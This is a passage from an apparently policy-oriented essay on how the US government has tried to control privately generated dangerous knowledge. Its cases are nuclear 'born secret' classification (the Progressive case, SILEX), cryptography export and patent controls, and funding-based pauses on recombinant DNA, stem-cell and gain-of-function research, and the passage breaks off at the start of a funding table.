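KMS Fusion was a private company that worked on laser fusion in the early 1970s. In laser fusion, lasers heat and squeeze a tiny amount of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei join and release energy. It could one day run a power station, but some of the physics is also relevant to hydrogen bombs.

Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Energy Department, told Secrecy News that the government had considered some of the company's technology classified "a long time before SILEX", the uranium process it classified in 2001. Siebert was recalling events from decades earlier and gave few details, though he warned that Wikipedia's account of the case was inaccurate in many ways. Quist mentions a dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s over Restricted Data from a private fusion company he does not name.

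The legal basis was probably the part of the definition that covers weapons design. The parts on producing special nuclear material and using it for energy would not obviously apply, because fusion fuel is not special nuclear material.

Research on inertial confinement fusion, the family of methods that includes laser fusion, stayed largely secret for about two decades. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary declassified most of the secret work between 1993 and 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

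The Commission also had trouble finding out about private discoveries. In 1972 it published a notice telling "any person" who worked on separating isotopes, the step that enriches uranium, to inform it once a process had been shown to work. The Commission would then say what had to stay secret. The Act already imposed a duty to report nuclear inventions, which suggests that officials didn't expect researchers to know the rule or follow it unprompted.

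### The Progressive: a magazine refuses

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who wanted to show that government secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was an illusion. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, that explained in general how the bomb worked. The government did not claim that he had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records what happened next:

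- February 27, 1979: The managing editor sends the article to the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's secrecy powers, and asks it to check the technical accuracy.
- March 1: The department's general counsel telephones and asks the magazine not to publish.
- March 2: Officials offer to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest can appear.
- March 7: The magazine's lawyer replies that it will publish unless a court stops it.
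- March 8: The government sues.
- March 9: Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbids publication.
- March 26: Warren issues a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the court decides the whole case.

Warren's orders were a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after publication, because a ban keeps the public from reading the material and judging it. Warren accepted that there was a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint. He said that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

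Warren relied on an exception the Supreme Court described in 1931, when it said a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. He thought technical details of the hydrogen bomb were the modern equivalent, because a nuclear war could begin without warning.

The magazine pointed to the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren saw three differences. The Pentagon Papers described events that were three to twenty years old, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered them. Warren decided that the Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article because publishing Restricted Data in a magazine counted as disclosing it.

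The magazine also argued that Morland had only collected public information, but the article contained ideas that Warren could not find in print. He also thought that choosing the right public facts and putting them together took skill, so a complete and accurate account could be dangerous even if the scattered facts were not.

He did not think that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because building one would take a large industry and many good scientists. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

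Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it to publish might help cause a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. The weakness of this reasoning is that it can justify almost any restraint when the feared harm is nuclear war, however slightly the article raises its probability. Warren did find that publication could materially shorten some countries' path to the bomb, but he relied on sworn statements from experts who disagreed.

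The judge didn't want to issue the injunction. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested an out-of-court settlement, so he gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept five mediators. They did not agree, and he issued it.

### How the case ended without an appeal decision

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. It had learned that two government reports containing the article's key ideas had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, because officials had declassified them by mistake. Newspapers and magazines had also printed parts of the story since March.

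Warren refused in a second opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (June 1979). He held that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them. He called the new press articles speculative and said only Morland's was accurate, detailed and complete.

Meanwhile, Charles Hansen, another private researcher, had described similar material in a letter to a senator. The government obtained a court order against a student publisher in Berkeley over that material, but someone else published it in September 1979. This made both lawsuits moot, because a court's decision could no longer make any practical difference. The government dropped the Wisconsin case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The restraint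 had lasted about six months.

The parties reached a final settlement a year later. The court released about 95 percent of the papers it had sealed, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The magazine paid its own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren kept his orders on the record.

The lawsuit also revealed some of what it was meant to keep secret. Officials normally refused to say whether an outsider's description of a weapon was correct. But in court, Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that Morland's article correctly described the basic principles, and the government made his statement public. Four scientists at the government's Argonne laboratory wrote to a senator to complain about this. The Energy Department classified their letter and kept it classified even after national publications had printed it in full.

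### SILEX: the owners agree

Critics of the born-secret doctrine won a procedural change in 1998. Under a new Energy Department regulation, only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, personally and in writing, and the department had to tell the public whenever this happened. The rule doesn't fit easily with the doctrine, because information that is secret from the moment it exists needs no decision to classify it.

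The Department of Energy first used the rule in June 2001. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers since 1992, and the American company USEC had bought the rights to develop it further in 1996. The department's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) was less than a page long and announced only that "certain elements" were now Restricted Data. An official told Secrecy News that the classification had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest it.

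The companies had little reason to object. A firm with a cheaper way to enrich uranium wants to keep it from competitors anyway, and it needs a federal license to build an enrichment plant in the United States. Secrecy did not stop the business either, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina that would use the process, over the objections of arms control groups including the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

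Secrecy News at first called SILEX unique, then corrected itself after a serving Energy Department official remembered another laser enrichment case. Patent records suggest there were many more. In 1979 the department renewed secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, and it told the House committee that all its orders on private applications at the time involved Restricted Data. Some of those inventors may have had earlier access to government secrets, so the figure doesn't show how many had worked entirely on their own.

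### Why the doctrine remains untested

Neither the Supreme Court nor any appeals court has decided whether the government may classify what a private person discovers independently. The centrifuge companies and the owners of SILEX did not sue. The *Progressive* case ended in a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

Even Warren did not rule directly on the doctrine. The House committee thought he had tacitly accepted it, because he held that the statute was neither too vague nor too broad. But he also held that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute, so a later court could agree with his result and still reject the doctrine.

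The government could also benefit from leaving the question open. Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, an Energy Department lawyer, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true" but denied that it was a deliberate policy.

Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and they expect courts to see such classification as a classic prior restraint.

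### Does the doctrine work?

The best argument for the doctrine is that a dangerous idea is equally dangerous whoever has it. Under an ordinary executive order, a private physicist who found a much easier way to make a bomb could legally publish it before any official had heard of it. The government told Warren that Congress had made such information secret from birth to give officials time to assess it. Delay can be valuable even if the secret eventually gets out. Warren's example was Hitler's rockets, which came too late to change the war.

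Bethe gave this some support. Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) quotes him as saying that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no real secrets but the hydrogen bomb did. Bethe also told the court that Morland's description went beyond anything in the public literature.

The main argument against the doctrine is that it punishes people for their own ideas without telling them clearly which ideas are forbidden. A researcher who works from library books has no classification stamp to warn her, and she may not know what the government has already released. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, told the House committee that it was "intolerable in a free society" for the government to claim that his own idea had always been restricted. He also said the doctrine could not work, because nobody can make published material secret again.

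The disagreement is partly about what Morland's success proved. To Warren, it showed that a talented person could create something dangerous out of harmless pieces. But if a freelance writer could do that, a government with a team of physicists presumably could too, and it could check its own work. India claimed a hydrogen bomb test in 1998 and North Korea claimed one in 2017, both so long after Morland's article that the information in it is unlikely to have been what those countries were missing.

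In these cases, the doctrine had the least effect where the government had no other means of control. Companies that needed government permits and licenses complied, and the government could probably have made the same secrecy a condition of granting them. It had no such power over a magazine, and even with a federal judge's help it delayed publication by only half a year. The doctrine's defenders can fairly answer that these are only the cases the public knows about. Court records would not show researchers who kept quiet out of fear of the law, or discoveries that the government successfully hid.

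## Why did controls on cryptography research give way?

The injunction against *The Progressive* rested on a law about nuclear energy. Congress never passed a similar law for cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, so officials had to use powers over arms exports, patents and research grants.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Until the 1970s, few Americans outside the government and its contractors did advanced work on codes, and officials could usually keep a discovery secret by not disclosing it. In 1937 an Army board decided that two cipher inventions by William Friedman, an Army cryptologist, were too important to describe even in a secret patent application. Congress paid him $100,000 in 1956 because secrecy had kept him from selling his inventions.

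### How outsiders caught up

By the early 1970s, banks and civilian agencies were sending private data between computers and needed a way to protect it. The National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that anybody could use, and in 1977 it published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which was based on an IBM design.

DES scrambles a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros (bits) that only the sender and receiver know. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so each extra bit doubles her work. The NSA pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, according to a declassified agency history described in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). This made DES 256 times easier to search than a 64-bit cipher, but 256 times harder than the NSA had wanted. Even with the shorter key, DES gave academics a serious modern cipher to study.

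Until then, two people who wanted to write in code had to share a secret key first, perhaps by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced a related system, RSA, which works like this:

1. The receiver picks two secret prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a second number, 3.
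2. The sender turns her message into a number, say 4. She raises it to the published power (4³ = 64), divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. The receiver uses his primes to work out a private number, 7. He raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, and the remainder is 4, the original message.

Splitting 33 into 3 and 11 is easy, but no one knows a practical way for ordinary computers to split a product hundreds of digits long. So an eavesdropper who knows the whole method and both published numbers still cannot read the message.

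Public-key encryption can be described in a few lines and needs no special material, so officials had nothing like uranium to control. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without secret documents but, according to its own history, "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified." British government mathematicians had found similar methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but researchers in the United States found them independently.

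The NSA also misjudged the demand for cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became its director in July 1977, thought the only buyers besides governments were drug dealers. He toured California to find out why young academics cared about codes, and they told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers. The market was still tiny, with American exports of cryptographic devices at $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979.

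### A letter about arms exports

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was planning a conference at Cornell. He claimed that publishing on cryptography could break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which listed codes as weapons and required a license to export weapons and technical data about them. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters for the journal *Science* found he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that nobody at the agency had told him to write.

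Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He promised that the university would defend Hellman in court but warned that Hellman himself would have to serve any jail sentence. He also advised against letting Hellman's two graduate students speak, so in October they stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

The government's lawyers agreed with Stanford's. In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when they covered cryptographic ideas from private scientists. It thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be legal if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed, citing an appeals court decision that allowed controls on missile data. The department replied that blueprints for military equipment were different from ideas.

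Officials kept the opinion private until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980, so the researchers argued with the NSA for almost two years without knowing that the Justice Department agreed with them.

### Secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

Patent law gave the NSA clearer authority. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented a device to protect computers from intruders, and a university foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, he received a secrecy order that let him discuss the device only with federal agents.

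Davida had no practical way to obey. He told the House Committee on Government Operations that he first heard of the order on the telephone, while students waiting to see him listened. The order required him to name the people who had a copy of his technical report, but his department might already have sent it to anybody who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he hadn't leaked it.

The Seattle inventor Carl Nicolai and his partners received an order at about the same time. They had built a voice scrambler for citizens band and marine radio, and several companies were interested, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Both orders attracted heavy press coverage. The Patent Office lifted Davida's in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October, and Nicolai's group received its patent in 1980.

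Inman blamed the Davida order on a middle manager who had not realized that the material was already public. He had approved the Nicolai order himself when his staff disagreed, because he preferred to err on the side of national security. Afterwards he required a board of senior staff to agree before the NSA requested another secrecy order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

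Inman also said that nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal. He was probably right, because a secrecy order requires a patent application and most academics published without filing one.

### Pressure through grants

But academics needed money, and much of it came from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In 1975 a researcher who also worked with the NSA told an NSF official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control, but one said they "would have to get a law passed."

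The NSF agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret objections. Reviewing proposals didn't always help the NSA, which had approved an earlier one by Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's history, that proposal was too general for reviewers to spot the threat.

In August 1980 an NSF official told Adleman that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal, and Inman called the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency would classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. After press coverage, the NSF gave him the grant that December but required him to report results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for officials to review them before publishing.

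MIT thought this condition conflicted with its policy and negotiated different wording for Rivest's grant in 1981. A panel of the National Academies recommended limits on such clauses in 1982, according to the Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA also began offering unclassified grants, which gave it some influence over researchers who accepted them.

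### Voluntary review before publication

Inman wanted a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer military limits on trade and the Carter administration was protective of academic freedom. He turned to negotiation instead. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

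The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because the members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial:

1. The NSA invites authors to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
2. The agency replies promptly and explains any change, deletion or delay it wants, as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
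4. Neither the author nor the journal has to take part or comply.

Davida was a member and wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real code systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. He also thought that electronic spying on private companies was a bigger danger than open research.

The NSA rarely objected. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency found two problems in the first 46 papers and settled both with the authors. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that authors had submitted more than 500 papers by January 1988, and that at least one researcher had dropped a publication at the agency's request. These figures leave out any important papers that researchers withheld because they expected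 an objection. The agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip past in this way.

Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. Inman later said that the review broke down after about a decade because cryptography had found so many uses.

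### A secrecy order on research from Israel

In 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Shamir, all at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. Their method is a "zero-knowledge" proof, which convinces the other side that a person knows a secret without revealing anything else about it.

In a simplified round with small numbers, all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 77. Alice's secret is 2, and her published number is 58, because 2 × 2 × 58 = 232, which leaves a remainder of 1.

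1. Alice picks a random number, 3, and sends its square, 9.
2. Bob flips a coin. For heads he asks for her random number, and for tails he asks for the random number times her secret.
3. It comes up tails, so she sends 3 × 2 = 6.
4. Bob computes 6 × 6 × 58 = 2,088, which leaves a remainder of 9. This matches what she sent in step 1, so he accepts.

Bob sees only 6, which tells him nothing about the secret because he doesn't know the 3. A cheat can prepare for only one side of the coin, so she passes each round half the time and passes 20 in a row about once in a million tries. Real versions use a number too large to factor.

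On January 6, 1987, three days before its six-month deadline, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a patent application at the Army's request. The inventors had to warn every American with whom they had discussed the work that disclosing it could lead to prison. They had already lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at a large mathematics congress in Berkeley.

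Colleagues and a New York Times reporter telephoned the NSA, and within two days the government rescinded the order, explaining that the inventors were not US citizens. Landau found that the application had gone to the defense agencies because it mentioned possible military uses, and that the Army's reviewers had not known the work was foreign or public. Shamir publicly thanked the NSA for helping behind the scenes. By then the agency had reasons to stay on good terms with researchers who sent it their papers voluntarily.

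### When a conversation counts as an export

Export law can also restrict what researchers say to each other inside the United States. The Commerce Department, which controls goods with both civilian and military uses, treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

Suppose an engineer from India works in Ohio on a temporary visa, and her manager explains an unpublished manufacturing process to her. He needs a license if he would have needed one to send the same information to India. If she becomes a permanent resident, he can tell her without a license. If the company publishes the process in a journal that anyone can buy, he can tell any foreigner about it without a license.

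Ordinary university research is also exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. They can lose the exemption if a sponsor can veto publication. Export law therefore mostly restricts unpublished knowledge, such as a company's trade secrets, and does little to stop someone who wants to publish.

Officials have sometimes tried to apply the rules more broadly. In February 1980 the Commerce Department barred foreign scientists from a conference in California on new computer technology. It relented after the State Department objected, but imposed conditions on what the speakers could share.

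The government treated encryption software more strictly than other published information. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's rules. Under those rules, publishing a program on the internet still counted as exporting it, though printing the same program in a book did not.

### The fight over products

In the 1990s the government concentrated on encryption products. A company could sell any cipher inside the United States, but from 1992 the easiest way to get permission to export mass-market software was to limit its keys to 40 bits. That allows about a trillion possible keys, 1/65,536 as many as DES. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, took eight days on borrowed computers to find the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit cipher in three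 and a half hours.

The White House also tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the police. On April 16, 1993, it announced "a voluntary program" for telephone security (quoted in USACM (1994), a report for a computing association). The program used the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the information needed to decrypt a chip's calls, and police with legal authority could get both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Labs showed that a user could forge the data that identified the chip to the police, because the data's checksum had only 16 bits and a computer could guess a valid one in less than an hour. Few people bought phones with the chip, partly because foreign customers did not want encryption that the US government could decrypt.

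Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and somebody put it on the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting a munition without a license. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code, the human-readable instructions, as a book. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

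Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials said he needed a license, and he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the full court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before that happened.

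Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to use encryption programs in a course open to foreign students. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a textbook chapter with the code printed on paper but would need a license to send the code electronically. He sued and lost in the trial court. In April 2000 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back because the government had changed the rules. Neither case produced a binding decision on whether the old controls were constitutional.

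The government relaxed the rules in steps:

- In late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.
- In 1998 it dropped the promise for 56-bit products and let banks, insurers and some other foreign customers buy stronger ones. That summer, a privacy group had built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.
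- In January 2000 it allowed retail products with any key length to go to most countries after a single review, and let people post source code on the internet if they notified the government.

The lawsuits probably mattered less than business pressure. Software companies complained that they were losing sales abroad, and in 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign products that used cryptography. The NSA had also changed its position and supported looser export rules in the late 1990s. Its defensive branch had already begun working to secure private networks, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

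### Did the controls fail?

If the aim was to keep ideas secret, the controls failed. Hellman gave his talk, the secrecy orders on Davida's and Nicolai's patent applications were lifted within months, and RSA became the basis of much of the encryption on the internet. The NSA could delay a researcher who depended on a patent or a grant, but never for long once the press heard about it.

Controls on products worked better than controls on research. From 1977 to 2000 the government kept the encryption in most exported mass-market software weak enough for a determined agency to break. Many companies sold the weak version everywhere because that was simpler than maintaining two. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments and others adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had feared.

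He gave a different reason, however. He said hardly anyone wanted strong encryption. Americans could buy it throughout and mostly didn't. Demand grew quickly only when people began shopping and banking on the web in the mid-1990s, so the export rules probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by about five years rather than twenty. This is a rough guess, since nobody can observe what software companies would have sold without the rules.

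The delay also did harm that lasted much longer than the rules. Web servers and browsers kept the old export ciphers so that they could work with old software. In March 2015 researchers in France and the United States disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could change the browser's request so that the server offered a 512-bit RSA key, the export limit of the 1990s. Many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker could then factor the key for about $100 of rented computing time and read the traffic. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates still offered these keys, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

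Two months later many of the same people published Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman method. About 8 percent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Neither disclosure included evidence that criminals or spies had used the attacks. Companies had been free to remove the weak ciphers for fifteen years, so the export rules were not the only cause.

Inman's view has changed. He told Stanford Magazine that if he had to decide again, he would worry less about losing intelligence and more about how quickly companies could get good encryption. One of his reasons was the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, which he blamed partly on weak security in private networks. Davida had made much the same argument in his 1981 dissent.

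## Why do research pauses tied to public money miss privately financed laboratories?

The National Science Foundation could make Leonard Adleman agree to a 60-day wait before publishing his cryptography research because he wanted its grant. A company that paid its own mathematicians could have ignored the request. Officials have met the same limit in biology, where they have tried several times to pause a line of research by withholding its funding.

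### How a funding condition binds

A research grant works much like a contract. An agency offers money on stated terms, and a laboratory accepts the terms by taking the money. If the laboratory breaks them, the agency can stop paying or refuse its future applications. If it lied about complying, the government can sue it for fraud. A laboratory that never took the money never agreed to the terms. Congress could regulate that laboratory by statute, but an administration alone can usually change only the terms of government grants.

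A condition on public funding can cover a single project or a whole institution. Suppose a university biologist has one federal grant and one grant from a private foundation. If the government forbids an experiment only on projects it pays for, she can do the experiment with the foundation's money. If the government instead makes the university promise that nobody on its staff will do the experiment, she cannot do it with the foundation's money either. Neither rule stops a start-up funded only by investors from doing the experiment.

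Congress has applied funding conditions to whole institutions before. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that federal aid to students at Grove City College, in Pennsylvania, made only the college's financial aid program subject to a law against sex discrimination. Four years later Congress extended the law to every part of any college that takes federal money. The Constitution limits such conditions, though. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that required groups using federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded program. A condition that banned an experiment would probably be easier to defend than one that banned publishing the results.

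### Recombinant DNA: scientists pause and companies start

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, planned in 1971 to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, urged her supervisor to stop the work, and Mertz gave it up.

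In 1974 many molecular biologists endorsed a voluntary pause on the experiments that worried them most. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to set conditions for the work to go ahead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on that meeting in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1 to P4, and required weakened organisms for some experiments.

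The guidelines bound researchers with NIH grants. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, helped found the company Genentech in 1976. Congress considered bills to extend the guidelines to private laboratories but passed none. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), commercial work soon made up at least 95 percent of all use of the technique, so rules tied to federal grants covered only a small part of it.

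Many companies followed the guidelines anyway. In 1980 the NIH added a procedure for firms to submit their work for review voluntarily, and The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported in 1981 that the biotechnology firm Biogen would be happy to abide by the guidelines. This is weak evidence that companies will obey a burdensome rule, because the NIH was relaxing the guidelines throughout these years. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the NIH exempted some experiments and cut duplicate reviews. Grants did not guarantee compliance either. Yi notes that university researchers in San Francisco broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

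### Cambridge regulates everyone

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted research at private laboratories that it did not fund. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held hearings. The city had broad legal power to prevent threats to public health, and that summer it stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents to study the danger.

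On February 7, 1977, the city council voted 9 to 0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It applied to "all recombinant DNA experiments in the City", whoever paid for them:

- Every laboratory had to follow the NIH guidelines, including later amendments, and some stricter local rules, such as testing altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
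- A city committee reviewed each research proposal and could visit the laboratory.
- The city banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment with the second level of weakened organism.
- A violator faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

The council tightened the rules when Biogen planned a factory in the city. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that it did so partly because private corporations rather than universities would do the work. The 1981 version required yearly inspections of large facilities. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered questions from city officials.

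A company that disliked these rules could have moved to the next town. Scheffler found that biotechnology firms came to prefer places with rules, because those towns were less likely to block a new building halfway through. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry to grow. The rules may well have reassured investors, but Boston also had Harvard and MIT, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

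### Stem cells: other people pay

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue in the body, and scientists first obtained them by destroying embryos a few days old. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. So when James Thomson isolated the cells at the University of Wisconsin in 1998, he used money from Geron, a California company, and worked in a laboratory separate from his federally funded one.

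On August 9, 2001, President Bush announced that the government would pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not on any made later. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories can keep growing and share. Officials counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 20 became available to researchers. Laboratories could still legally make new lines if they used no federally funded equipment or staff. Some universities bought a second set of microscopes and freezers so they could work on new lines as well as do federally funded research.

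Private and state money soon followed. In 2004 Douglas Melton of Harvard announced 17 new stem-cell lines made without federal funds. That November, California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research, or roughly $300 million a year for about ten years. The NIH was then spending about $40 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. Lawsuits held up most of the California money until 2007.

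The limit slowed American research at first. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American output in the field fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. Laboratories without rich donors presumably took longer to recover. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

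### Gain-of-function research: from a pause to a ban

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, such as by helping it spread, so that scientists can learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had altered a bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. After several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government announced in October 2014 that it would pause funding for such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked laboratories without federal money to pause as well but could not require them to.

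The NIH stopped about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them continue. It lifted the pause in December 2017, and a panel began to review proposals before the government funded them, though it reviewed only a handful. Work that a university funded itself could escape review. In 2022, when Boston University researchers combined two strains of the Covid virus, the university said it had not needed to tell the NIH, partly because it had paid for the experiments itself.

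President Biden's administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), suspended federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research through the terms of existing grants. It also told agencies to put new terms in every life-science award. Recipients must agree that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue violators for fraud. Violators can also lose federal life-science money for up to five years.

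Trump's order gave officials 180 days, until early November 2025, to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research when it is done without federal money. If they lacked the legal authority to do this, they were to propose legislation by the same date.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was released on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. In a footnote, officials conceded that stopping all such research would take "additional statutory action" and left privately funded work to a working group.

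The new policy combines conditions on projects with conditions on institutions. Suppose a university takes federal money for cancer research, and a donor pays another of its laboratories to make a virus more contagious:

1. The university must screen all its life-science research, including the donor's project.
2. It must report the project each year to its main federal life-science funder.
3. The policy "strongly encourages" the university to have procedures for stopping such work, but the ban itself covers only federal money.

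The same duties would apply to a company that accepted federal life-science money, but a company that takes none doesn't have to screen or report. Officials encourage it to adopt similar oversight and warn that refusing could hurt its chances of getting federal money later, which matters only if it expects to apply. The policy also generally does not cover purely computational biology.

Under these rules, researchers responding to a declared public health or agricultural emergency can get a review within 30 days instead of the usual 90 if the likely benefits exceed the risks. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.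 Agencies were due to give institutions detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### Who pays for American research

Funding conditions covered much more American research in the 1960s, when the government paid for most of it. Federal research funding peaked as a share of GDP in 1964, at 1.86 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). GDP was then about $686 billion, so the government paid about $12.8 billion of the $19.1 billion the country spent on research, or 67 percent. The 2024 figures below are estimates from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

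| | 1964 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
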